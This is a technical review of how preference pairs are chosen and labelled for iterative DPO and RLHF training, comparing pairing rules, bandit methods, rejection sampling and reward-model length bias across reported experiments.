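*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that many methods collect preferences on behaviour that is rare under the current policy, which improves the reward model overall but hardly helps the policy. It proposes querying the current policy's recent behaviour instead. By the lemma, that covers only one side of the pair, and the method may miss a better policy that behaves differently.

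### Weighting the reward by its effect on the policy

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, turn policy information into a number that developers can minimise. For small errors $h$ in the feature weights, the shortfall is about $\tfrac12 h^\top G h$, with

$$G = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]\big].$$

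A feature matters only if it varies among the policy's responses to the same prompt. If every response cites sources, a small error in the weight on citing sources causes no shortfall. With total Fisher information $I$, the expected shortfall is about $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(G I^{-1})$. Du and colleagues prove that, with many labels, no estimator can have a smaller worst-case expected shortfall over nearby reward functions, and they construct one that achieves this bound.

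PILAF gives extra weight to pairs with large gaps, which cancels the factor $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher information. The information is then proportional to $G$, with gradients in place of features, so PILAF gathers information about each direction in proportion to its importance.

That isn't the best way to divide a fixed number of labels, though. Suppose one feature matters 100 times as much as another, and each label gives one unit of information about only one of them. Dividing $n$ labels in the ratio 100 to 1 gives an expected shortfall of $101/n$, the same as an even split. The best ratio is the square root of that, 10 to 1, which gives $60.5/n$.

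Du and colleagues tested their criterion on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous chatbot responses. They selected judgments from 17 language models and added a small number of human labels. Such judges have biases of their own. If a judge likes long responses, a pair in which the better response is also longer can't separate quality from length. Their method therefore subtracts the information that could equally well reflect the judge's bias. The table shows the average shortfall, in thousandths, relative to a policy fitted to separate human data:

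| How the method chose comparisons | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 |
| Random | 4.88 |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 |
| Policy-weighted, adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 |

Entropy sampling did worse than using no new labels at all, which is strong evidence against choosing pairs only because their outcome is uncertain. The support for policy weighting is weaker. Without the bias adjustment, policy weighting did slightly worse than D-optimal design, which is meant to learn the reward everywhere. The experiment used only two reward features per response, so there may have been few irrelevant directions to ignore. The best method predicted human choices with 58.3% accuracy, barely above the 58.2% for random selection.

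### Comparing only plausible winners

The bandit literature has a simple rule for finding policy information. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call it Maximum-Informative-Pair, or MaxInP. After some random comparisons to get started, each round has three steps:

1. Fit the feature weights to all labels so far.
2. Keep each response that could still be the best. Against every rival, its fitted reward gap plus a margin of $w\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ must be positive.
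3. Among the remaining responses, compare the two with the largest $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$.

In the two-feature example, step 2 discards every response without sources, because the labels already show that adding sources would improve it. Step 3 then compares a response with a worked example to one without.

The proof depends on the restriction to plausible winners. With high probability, the best response survives step 2, and any other survivor is worse than it by at most $2w$ times the uncertainty of the gap between them. That uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty of the pair that step 3 chooses. So in every round, either both chosen responses are close to the best, or the label is very informative. The total shortfall of both responses therefore grows like $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

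Saha and Gopalan also prove that no algorithm can beat $\sqrt{dT}$. Their second, more complicated algorithm matches this limit when the number of responses is small, but they report that MaxInP often does better in experiments.

The exploring policy of Xiong and colleagues applies the same idea to whole policies, with the KL limit in place of step 2, but one response in each comparison always comes from the exploiting policy. The lemma supports that choice, because the error that matters is the error in comparing the optimal policy with the current one. MaxInP may use a label on two candidates that the current policy rarely generates, which helps eliminate one of them but doesn't directly test the current policy.

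Later rules move towards keeping a good response in the pair. MaxPair-UCB, as *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) describes it, drops the set of plausible winners and picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) compared several rules in simulations with 32 options and five features. It suggests that MaxInP's results may have differed from those of two rivals because MaxInP considers only uncertainty, while each rival includes at least one option that maximises the estimated reward.

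*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to rewards learned by a neural network. The first response in each pair is always the one with the highest predicted reward. The second is chosen by optimism or by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward function at random and picks the best response under it. This is almost exactly the pairing that follows from the lemma.

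By contrast, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) pairs a fixed baseline policy with one that maximises expected reward plus an information bonus. The bonus rewards learning about a simplified version of the environment, so the method needn't learn every detail. But the fixed baseline risks the problem in Li and Yan's second example, where a weak comparison response loses to both good responses, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better.

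For language models, rules that pick from a list of responses are limited, like best-of-$n$ selection, to responses that the developers have sampled.

### Information and the training signal

A comparison can move the model a long way without teaching the developers anything new. In the linear case that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses, every pair's DPO update starts with the same weight, ½, whatever its true gap. The table compares the average push on the implicit gap at the start of training, $\sigma(z^*) - \tfrac12$ for a true gap of $z^*$, with the two kinds of Fisher information:

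| True gap | Information about the gap | Information about the scale | Average DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 8.5 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

When two responses are equally good, each label still pushes the model, but opposite labels cancel out, so on average the model doesn't move. The labels are still informative because they show that the gap is small. With a gap of 8.5, nearly all labels push the same way, but almost none of them reveals how large the gap is. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this for whole prompts, showing that a prompt can't produce a large DPO update if the preference probabilities for its pairs vary little.

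This resolves an apparent conflict with the sampler of Shi, Zhou and Du, whose inverse-slope weight favours large gaps. It draws pairs with a gap of 5 about 38 times as often as pairs with a gap of 0, although each label on a gap-5 pair carries only about 1/38 as much information about the gap. Their main theorems assume exact win rates, so the extra weight only helps DPO fit large gaps faster.

With real labels, drawing such pairs 38 times as often would measure every reward gap equally well. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) recommends the opposite, allocating comparisons in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Evenly matched pairs then get the most labels because their results are the noisiest, and every win rate would be measured equally well. Both allocations are sensible for their purpose, but neither depends on which of the responses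 a good policy would write.

Weighting the loss is riskier than collecting more labels. When the gap is 5, the weaker response wins about once in 150 comparisons. A weighted loss would give that surprising label 38 times the weight of a label on an even pair.

The training loss also affects which pairs are useful. Melikidze and colleagues tested two bandit rules that often pair two strong responses. With DPO, these rules improved the average benchmark score by only 0.016 and 0.023, less than random pairs did. They attribute this to the small quality differences within the pairs. But one of the rules, a form of Thompson sampling, did much better with two other preference losses when the dataset was large. Pairs of strong responses may therefore be poor training data for DPO in particular.

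### How the pairing rules compare

The ratings below assume that a judge labels every pair, that labels are scarce and that $\beta$ is small.

| Pair | Reward information | Policy information | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | Low once responses grow alike | Low if better responses are rare | Fades over time |
| Exploiting policy and its most uncertain partner | High within the KL limit | High | Unpredictable |
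| Optimistic policy and its predecessor | Medium | High if the guess is plausible | Medium, fades as policies converge |
| Current policy and reference policy | High for rare responses, low between good ones | High early, often low later | High once the policies differ |
| Opposite tilts | Medium for fitted features, low elsewhere | Medium near the optimum | High |
| Best and worst of $n$ | Depends on the spread of rewards | Medium for fitted features, low elsewhere | High |

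Xiong and colleagues' rule arguably produces the comparisons that are most informative about the optimal policy, because the policies it considers pairing with the exploiting one include the optimal policy with high probability. Li and Yan's rule comes close, since it compares a guess at the optimal policy with the policy that guess is meant to improve on. Both judgments rest on theory that assumes simple rewards or a short list of responses.

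Comparisons with the reference policy's responses are informative early on, when the reference policy may still write good responses that the current policy undervalues. They become less informative later if the reference policy loses nearly every comparison, unless a large earlier dataset makes up for this.

The value of best-against-worst pairs is harder to judge. The best sample is the fitted reward's guess at the optimum, and the worst sample poorly represents what the current policy usually writes. Pairing the best sample with an ordinary draw fits the lemma better. Compared with best-against-worst pairs, this loses little information about the scale when rewards vary moderately and provides far more when they vary widely. However, it seldom includes a response that the fitted reward wrongly ranks low.

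Developers can use different pairs for the two purposes. They could ask people to compare an exploiting response with a plausible alternative and fit a reward model to those judgments. The reward model could then rank many samples to produce high-contrast pairs for DPO that need no human labels.

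## What each pairing does to the preference data

Comparisons from every round usually stay in the dataset, and DPO trains on all of them. After three rounds of equal size, two thirds of the pairs come from older policies. The pairing rule therefore also determines which kinds of response recur as winners and losers. The table shows what accumulates under each rule if $\beta$ is small and the policy improves each round.

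| Pair | Position relative to the current policy | Reward gap | What the pairs rarely contain | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | Both typical | Small | Responses the policy has stopped writing | Gaps shrink |
| Exploiting and exploring policy | One typical, one up to the KL limit away | Unpredictable | Differences that old labels have settled | New differences, then smaller ones |
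| Optimistic policy and its predecessor | One typical, one from the last round | Moderate | Responses both policies have dropped | The partner improves too |
| Current and reference policy | One typical, one further away each round | Large later | Close contests between good responses | Labels become one-sided |
| Opposite tilts | One on each side | Wider than for plain pairs | Rare responses that the fitted reward undervalues | Gaps widen as the policy leaves the reference policy |
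| Best and worst of $n$ | Both plausible | Large | Two good responses | The whole pool improves |

### Why a fixed partner makes labels one-sided

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy for KL weight $\beta$ then has a bell curve of the same width, shifted up by $1/\beta$. As training moves the current policy towards that optimum, it wins more and more of its comparisons with the reference policy:

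| Lead in average reward | Comparisons the current policy wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 6 | 99.4% |

At a lead of 6, the reference policy's response would win only about 130 of the 20,000 comparisons in a round. If both responses came from the current policy, the better one would win about 72% of the time, whatever the lead. Real rewards presumably have a ceiling, so the lead would eventually stop growing, and the rewards of the current policy's responses would cluster just below it.

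When nearly every winner comes from the current policy, that policy's stylistic habits help predict the winner. Curci and colleagues found the same effect in pairs from two models of different sizes. Iterative training can amplify these habits. For example, if the current policy often opens with a compliment and the reference policy rarely does, DPO can reinforce the habit, and the next round's winners will contain even more compliments.

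Pairing each policy with its predecessor limits this effect, because the partner picks up most of the same habits one round later.

### Few comparisons between good responses

Best-against-worst pairs have a different weakness, which is that they rarely compare two good responses. In a quarter of random pairs, both responses are better than the policy's median response. With the best and worst of eight samples, this happens only when all eight are above the median, or on average once in 256 prompts. A reward model trained on best-against-worst pairs therefore learns a lot about separating good responses from bad ones but very little about ranking the good ones. That ranking matters because the optimal policy writes mostly good responses, so its probabilities depend on how they rank.

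This may be why the pairs Melikidze and colleagues built from a large and a very small Qwen3 model worked well for DPO but produced such a poor reward model.

The problem shrinks over time if both responses come from the latest policy, but not if one comes from a fixed reference policy. In the bell-curve example, the best of eight samples is on average 2.85 above the worst. Once the policy has improved by that much, its worst sample is typically as good as its best was in the first round, so the new pairs compare responses that would all have counted as good then.

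### Drawing both responses from the estimated optimum

The opposite approach is to compare only responses that the optimal policy might write. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO estimates the distribution $\pi^*$, so ideally both responses should come from $\pi^*$ itself. Their method, RSO, uses the best available estimate of it:

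1. Train a reward model on existing human comparisons.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 responses from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.
3. Accept a response with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Continue until eight responses are accepted.
4. Form pairs from these eight, let the reward model pick the winners, and train on the result.

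With $\beta = 0.5$, a response whose reward is 1 below the best has a 14% chance of being accepted. A very large $\beta$ accepts everything, and a $\beta$ near zero keeps only the top responses. A value of 0.5 worked best in a test of four values from 0 to 5, so some variety among the accepted responses seems to help.

The experiments used a 770-million-parameter policy and an 11-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the share of comparisons with the human-chosen target text that the DPO-trained policy won, according to a larger language model:

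| Source of the training pairs | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Other models, with human labels | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| SFT model, with reward-model labels | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Estimated optimum, with reward-model labels | 71.9% | 41.0% |

Human raters also chose the RSO model's responses most often on both tasks. In dialogue, though, most of the gain came from replacing the old pairs with the SFT model's own responses, and sampling from the estimated optimum added little.

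RSO's main weakness is its acceptance rate, which is tiny when $\beta$ is small and good responses are rare. Xiong and colleagues therefore split the rejection sampling into several steps, as described earlier, which raised the gold reward from 2.25 to 2.59 in their experiment. Iterative DPO has since taken a similar approach, retraining the policy between rounds so that it can sample better responses directly.

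### How a proxy reward model's biases build up

When a reward model chooses or labels the pairs, its biases enter the dataset too. The best-documented one is a bias toward long responses. Dong and colleagues measured correlations between reward and length of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own model. Selecting the best and worst responses magnifies the effect of these seemingly small correlations. Suppose reward and length both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.19, and the higher-scoring response always wins. The winner is then the longer response in 56% of random pairs, but in 65% of pairs made from the best and worst of eight samples. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures are 52% and 55%. A model trained on these pairs with DPO learns to write longer responses, so the next round's samples start from a higher average length, and the same selection again favours the longer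 ones.

In Xiong and colleagues' test of Hybrid GSHF, which pairs the current policy with the reference policy, the average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Repeated rounds don't fully explain the increase, since offline DPO averaged 241 and RSO averaged 275. All these methods relied on labels from UltraRM-13B, directly or through a reward model trained on them, so UltraRM-13B's tendency to score longer responses higher probably affects length more than the pairing rule does.

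In the larger experiment, which used best-of-8 sampling and the same judge, the final model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 30.49% to 24.17% after correcting for length, so part of its apparent quality came from writing longer responses.

With best-against-worst selection, Dong and colleagues' final responses averaged 745 in length when scored with UltraRM-13B and 656 with their own reward model. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character lowered the average to 382. A penalty like this only works for a bias that developers have noticed and can measure.

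Stronger selection can also raise the proxy's score without improving the responses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried a knockout tournament among the eight accepted responses, which puts more high-scoring responses into the training pairs. The policy's win rate rose from 92.4% to 93.4% when the reward model judged it, but went from 71.9% to 71.7% when the larger language model did.

Developers can't detect the problem from the training loss. Dong and colleagues saw a lower loss with UltraRM-13B than with their own reward model, but the resulting model did worse on most benchmarks. They suggest that UltraRM-13B's labels were more consistent and so easier to learn.

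### What DPO does with missing responses

The sampling distribution also affects which policies DPO can end up with. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss only fixes the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Suppose the labels compare A with B and never include C, and the best policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B. A policy that writes A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that writes A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%, even if C is terrible. The true objective $J$ would differ between these policies because it includes the reward of every response the policy writes.

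Kim and colleagues also find that one DPO training step makes a response more likely if it beats its partners more often than the model predicts, and less likely if it beats them less often. The size of the change also depends on how often the response appears in the data.

The partner therefore affects how DPO updates even a very good response. If the model predicts that the response will win 99% of its comparisons with weak partners and it wins 97%, DPO makes it less likely. Against stronger partners, the same response might win more often than predicted and become more likely.

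According to the theorem, a response that never appears in the data gets no update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves the same for a high-reward response and recommends checking that such responses are well represented. Both results are idealised, since a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses and their probabilities must add up to one. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, unrelated responses hardly changed, but one that resembled the winner became more likely. Training on many pairs at once made many winners less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similar responses updating the shared parameters in different directions.

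In their simplified model, each response is a number, and its reward falls with the square of its distance from a target. One sampler makes two plain draws from the policy, and the other pairs the best of $K$ samples with a plain draw. Higher curvature of the loss generally makes the best parameters easier to locate. If the policy's average is three standard deviations from the target and $K$ is large enough, best-of-$K$ sampling gives about five times the curvature of two plain draws. Once the policy is centred on the target, best-of-$K$ sampling picks responses close to that centre, and the curvature is at most three quarters of what plain draws give. In this model, best-of-$K$ sampling therefore helps most in the early rounds.

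Kim and colleagues also tested better winners on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They replaced the winners in a public dataset with the highest-scoring of the model's own responses, trained on the new pairs, and repeated the process. The first new model beat a model trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time, and the second beat that same model 58.6% of the time. But the new winners also came from the model itself, so the gains may not be due to higher scores alone.

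### Distant losers and the choice of β

A response that the current policy almost never writes can distort training when it appears as the loser. DPO can widen the implicit reward gap just by making the loser less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, dividing the loser's probability by 22,000 raises the gap by 1. If the policy already writes the loser only once in a million responses, this frees less than a millionth of the total probability for better responses. The loss falls, but the model's output barely changes, apart from side effects on responses that resemble the loser. In later rounds, this problem is increasingly likely in pairs that include a response from the reference policy and in pairs kept from early rounds.

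One option is to adjust $\beta$ to the data. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a dialogue dataset. The low-gap version contained the original human-labelled pairs, and the high-gap version replaced each losing response with the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap pairs, but a higher $\beta$ improved the result on high-gap pairs.

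This makes sense because a higher $\beta$ limits how far the model must move to fit a given gap. For an implicit gap of 5, the ratio between winner and loser must change by a factor of $e^{50}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, but only by $e^{10}$ at $\beta = 0.5$. Their method sets $\beta$ separately for each training batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit gap, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the adjustment. The method also drops 20% of the pairs in each batch, mostly those with unusual gaps. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.4% to 43.4%.

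There are two reasons for caution. First, $\beta$ also determines the optimal policy, so a $\beta$ that changes from batch to batch no longer corresponds to a single objective $J$. Second, the motivating experiment changed both the gap and the source of the losing responses, so the SFT model's style may have caused the trouble.

Later work suggests that large gaps aren't harmful in themselves. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) drew 200 responses per prompt and built pairs from seven points in the reward distribution. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing a winner two standard deviations above the mean with a loser two standard deviations below it gave a win rate of 48.2%. When the loser was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%. All the responses came from the same model, so this is a cleaner test of the gap than the one in *β-DPO*.

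Pairing the best sample with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. With these pairs, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 brought no steady improvement, and results got worse for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They recommend using the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of only five as the loser. They treat this loser as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although in a normal distribution the worst of five averages only about 1.2 below.

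*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the choice of losers from theory. If the winners come from the reference policy, it derives an ideal distribution for the losers, which works out as

$$\pi_l(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)}.$$

This is the reference policy tilted towards low rewards, as in PILAF. The formula works because, among pairs of the same two responses, it makes each response win exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Generating such data would require the true reward but no judge. Best-against-worst pairs don't match these win rates because the higher-scoring response always wins.

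### Whether one policy's data can serve another

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response A beats response B does not depend on which model wrote them. Old labels therefore stay valid for fitting a reward, whatever policy the developers train next, but how useful they are depends on whether the old pairs contain the differences relevant to the new policy.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* measures this with a factor $C$, the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the variance under the optimal policy to the variance under the policy that supplied the pairs. Suppose the optimal policy gives a worked example in half of its responses and the old policy did so in 1%. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so $C$ is at least 25. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the error of any method that learns from $n$ pairs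 from a fixed policy shrinks no faster than $C/n$. In this example, developers could need 25 times as many labels on the old policy's pairs as on pairs from a well-matched policy.

The RSO experiments suggest that old human labels can be reused by training a reward model on them to judge the SFT model's own responses. In dialogue, this worked much better than running DPO directly on the old pairs. Both methods used the same human labels, but the reward model let the policy train on responses it could plausibly write. The advantage is less certain for summarisation. The larger language model slightly favoured the policy trained on relabelled responses, but human raters picked the policy trained on the old pairs about twice as often (21% against 10%, with RSO's responses as the third option).

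Relabelling adds no new human information, though, so new labels are most valuable for the kinds of response that only the new policy writes.

Developers can also plan a dataset to serve many policies. *Coverage Improvement* proposes choosing some of the pairs before training so that together they span every direction in feature space, then mixing these with pairs from the current policy. In theory, this removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. But developers must know the features in advance, an assumption that neural reward models don't satisfy.

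## What direct experimental comparisons show

A fair test of a pairing rule changes where the two responses come from and keeps the starting model, prompts, judge and number of labels the same. *RLHF Workflow* reports strong scores but used a single pairing rule, so its results can't show whether another rule would have done better. The greedy-sampling simulations had only six possible responses. PILAF's experiments and similar ones by several other groups come closer to a fair test.

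### Changing the source of the second response

Shi, Zhou and Du compared four kinds of pair: two responses from the reference policy, two from the current policy, one from each, and their own Mix-P, which uses tilted pairs. On Safe-RLHF, a dataset about safety, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. On Iterative-Prompt, a more general collection, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run had three rounds on 10,000 prompts. One reward model labelled the training pairs and also compared the trained model with the reference model on 2,000 test prompts. The table gives the trained model's win rate in percent, with the spread across three random seeds:

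| Pair | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the reference policy | 70.4 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
| Two from the current policy | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| Current and reference policy | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 80.3 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Mix-P | 71.9 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

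Including the current policy produces the biggest gain. Replacing one of the two reference responses with one from the current policy adds 5.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 3.1 on Iterative-Prompt. The final win rates of the three rules that use the current policy differ by at most 2.4 points.

On Safe-RLHF, Mix-P leads the next two rules by four to five times the standard error, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On Iterative-Prompt, it leads plain pairs by 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.1, so that lead could be due to chance. The three seeds also share the same first round, so complete runs probably vary more than the table shows.

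The reference partner's results on Iterative-Prompt appear to fit the argument against fixed partners. It was 2.8 points ahead of plain pairs after round two and 1.4 points behind after round three. That deficit is only 1.5 standard errors, so the test win rates alone don't establish that the reference partner ended up worse. The evidence that its improvement slowed is stronger, since round three added 1.8 points with the reference partner and 6.0 points with plain pairs. On the training prompts, plain pairs finished ahead, 84.0% to 81.1%, a difference well outside the spread.

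On Safe-RLHF, the reference partner did not fall behind, possibly because the policy had improved less there. After round two, the policy beat the reference model on 70% of the test prompts, compared with 80% on Iterative-Prompt, so the pairs were less one-sided.

However, the slowdown can't have quite the same cause as in Li and Yan's example, where a weak partner wins so rarely that developers need thousands of labels to estimate its win rate. Shi, Zhou and Du trained on the win probability implied by the reward model's scores for each pair, not on a single random verdict, so their labels lacked that noise. More likely causes are that DPO corrects errors in large gaps slowly and that the pairs seldom compared two good responses.

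### A bonus for rarely seen responses

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested COPO, a count-based form of optimism, in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. COPO adds a bonus to the DPO objective that is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times a response has already appeared. The elliptical norm gives the same formula when every response has its own feature.

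A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so COPO has to count similar responses together. It does this with a small network and random coin flips:

1. Each time a response comes up, flip 20 coins and score each one +1 or −1.
2. Train the network to predict the scores from the language model's internal representation of the response.
3. Square the network's outputs and average them to estimate $1/N$.

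The flips are random, so the network's best prediction is their average. The average score over $m$ flips of one coin has an expected square of $1/m$. The network's output is therefore large for a response unlike any earlier one and near zero for a familiar one.

The experiments followed SELM's procedure for three rounds. A small ranking model called PairRM chose the best and worst of three responses, one new and two stored. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The win rates in the first three columns are corrected for length.

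| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 | 32.18 |
| SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 | 34.78 |
| COPO | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 | 32.94 |

Bai and colleagues also tried online DPO with the best of five samples as the exploring response, which scored 34.12. The ranking favors exploration, but the scores span only 2.4 points. Xie and colleagues warned that changing the random seed can move such scores by three to four points, and Bai and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds. Without the length correction, COPO is less than a point ahead of online DPO and behind SELM. The training methods also differed, since COPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the baseline results came from training the full model.

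Most of COPO's advantage also appeared too early for exploration to explain it. COPO led online DPO by 2.8 points after round one and by 2.4 after round three. The starting model wrote all the new responses for round one before any training with the bonus, so the bonus could not have improved those pairs. With Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead was 5.9 points after round one and 4.7 at the end. These leads probably come from the changed loss or from LoRA rather than from more informative comparisons.

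A smaller test by Bai and colleagues, which kept only 20% of the dataset, gives better evidence for exploration. COPO's lead over online DPO grew from 1.7 points after round one to 3.6 after round three. This is consistent with new responses mattering more when those already in the dataset cover less.

The choice of reward model affected scores more than the choice of method. Replacing the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter model raised COPO's score by 6.2 points and SELM's by 4.5.

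### How good the losing response should be

Xiao and colleagues studied how good the two responses should be when both come from the same policy. They trained 84 models, using 21 pairings of reward levels on each of four starting models. They scored the responses with a reward model and evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

In a follow-up with Llama 3 8B Instruct, they drew 400 responses per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent, with reward levels in standard deviations (SD) from the mean for each prompt:

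| Losing response | Winner: best of 400 | Winner: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |

With the usual best-against-worst rule, the win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the reward gap becomes so large that the DPO loss is close to zero and training fits outliers.

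The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 400 responses are each about 3 SD from the mean. Pairing the best with a response 2 SD below the mean then gives a gap of about 5 SD. Pairing the worst with a response 2 SD above the mean gives the same gap, but the win rate is almost ten points lower. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The problem seems to be the worst response itself. The worst of 400 may be garbled or off topic, and learning to avoid such a response would do little for a model that almost never writes one.

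When the preferred response was the best of 400 samples, training with a rejected response of mean reward worked nearly as well as training with one 2 SD below the mean. This supports the earlier argument, based on the performance difference lemma, for pairing the best sample with a typical one.

But these results cover only one round of training, so they don't show how the pairs affect later rounds. The reward model both chose and labelled the pairs, so the experiment tests which pairs give DPO a useful training signal, not which would reveal most about a human judge's preferences.

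### Pairs the policy can't yet rank

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, compared ways of choosing which response pairs to label. They sampled eight responses per prompt, giving 28 possible pairs, from a Llama 3 8B model already trained with one round of offline DPO. For each prompt, they sent the judge, PairRM, either the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. They also ranked pairs across the whole dataset and kept only those with the smallest or largest gaps.

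Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps produced the best models, and training on those with the largest gaps produced the worst, with random pairs in between. This held for different amounts of training data and for both methods of selecting pairs. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to a training set of 15,000 others produced a worse model than training on the 15,000 alone.

The advantage lasted over three rounds of 5,000 pairs each. The model improved every round with the smallest-gap pairs, whereas with random pairs it improved for a round or two and then got worse.

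This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that small gaps make poor training data, because the two groups measured different gaps. Xiao and colleagues used the gap in the judge's reward, whereas Yang and colleagues used the policy's own prediction of that gap. The average DPO push is the judge's win rate minus the win rate the policy predicts. If the true gap is 3, the push is 0.45 when the policy predicts a gap of 0, and it falls to zero when the policy predicts 3. The best pair for DPO therefore has a large gap that the policy has not yet learned. Choosing small predicted gaps helps find such pairs, but it also picks up pairs of equally good responses.

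Pairs of almost equal responses are less of a problem with PairRM than they would be with people. PairRM labels a given pair the same way every time, even when the difference in quality is tiny. People would often disagree about such pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs are harder to annotate than others. Du and colleagues found that entropy sampling, which also selects pairs with predictions near 50%, did worse than collecting no labels. The results of Yang and colleagues may therefore not carry over to human raters.

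They also conflict with PILAF's experiments, in which pairing the best and worst of eight responses by implicit reward did slightly better than plain pairs. The difference may be partly due to the measures used, since Feng and colleagues report the objective $J$, which rewards staying close to the reference policy, while Yang and colleagues report only win rates.

Yang and colleagues also varied how the labels were divided among rounds, keeping the total fixed. Starting with many labels and ending with few gave a win rate of 13.5% as judged by GPT-4, equal rounds gave 13.1%, and starting with few gave 12.1%. Equal rounds scored slightly higher when PairRM was the judge. Labels collected early improve the policy that writes all later responses, but the differences are too small to support a firm rule.

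### When random pairs are good enough

Oh and colleagues make the strongest empirical case against choosing pairs carefully. They compared random selection with an active rule on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction tasks. They tested four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. They ran each combination with three seeds and about 10,000 prompts.

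Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It did especially well with the strongest judges. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5 7B trained on random pairs beat its starting model in 54.7% of comparisons. Training on actively chosen pairs gave 49.0%, no improvement over the starting model. With the two smaller versions of GPT-5 as judges, random selection led by 6.5 and 4.3 points.

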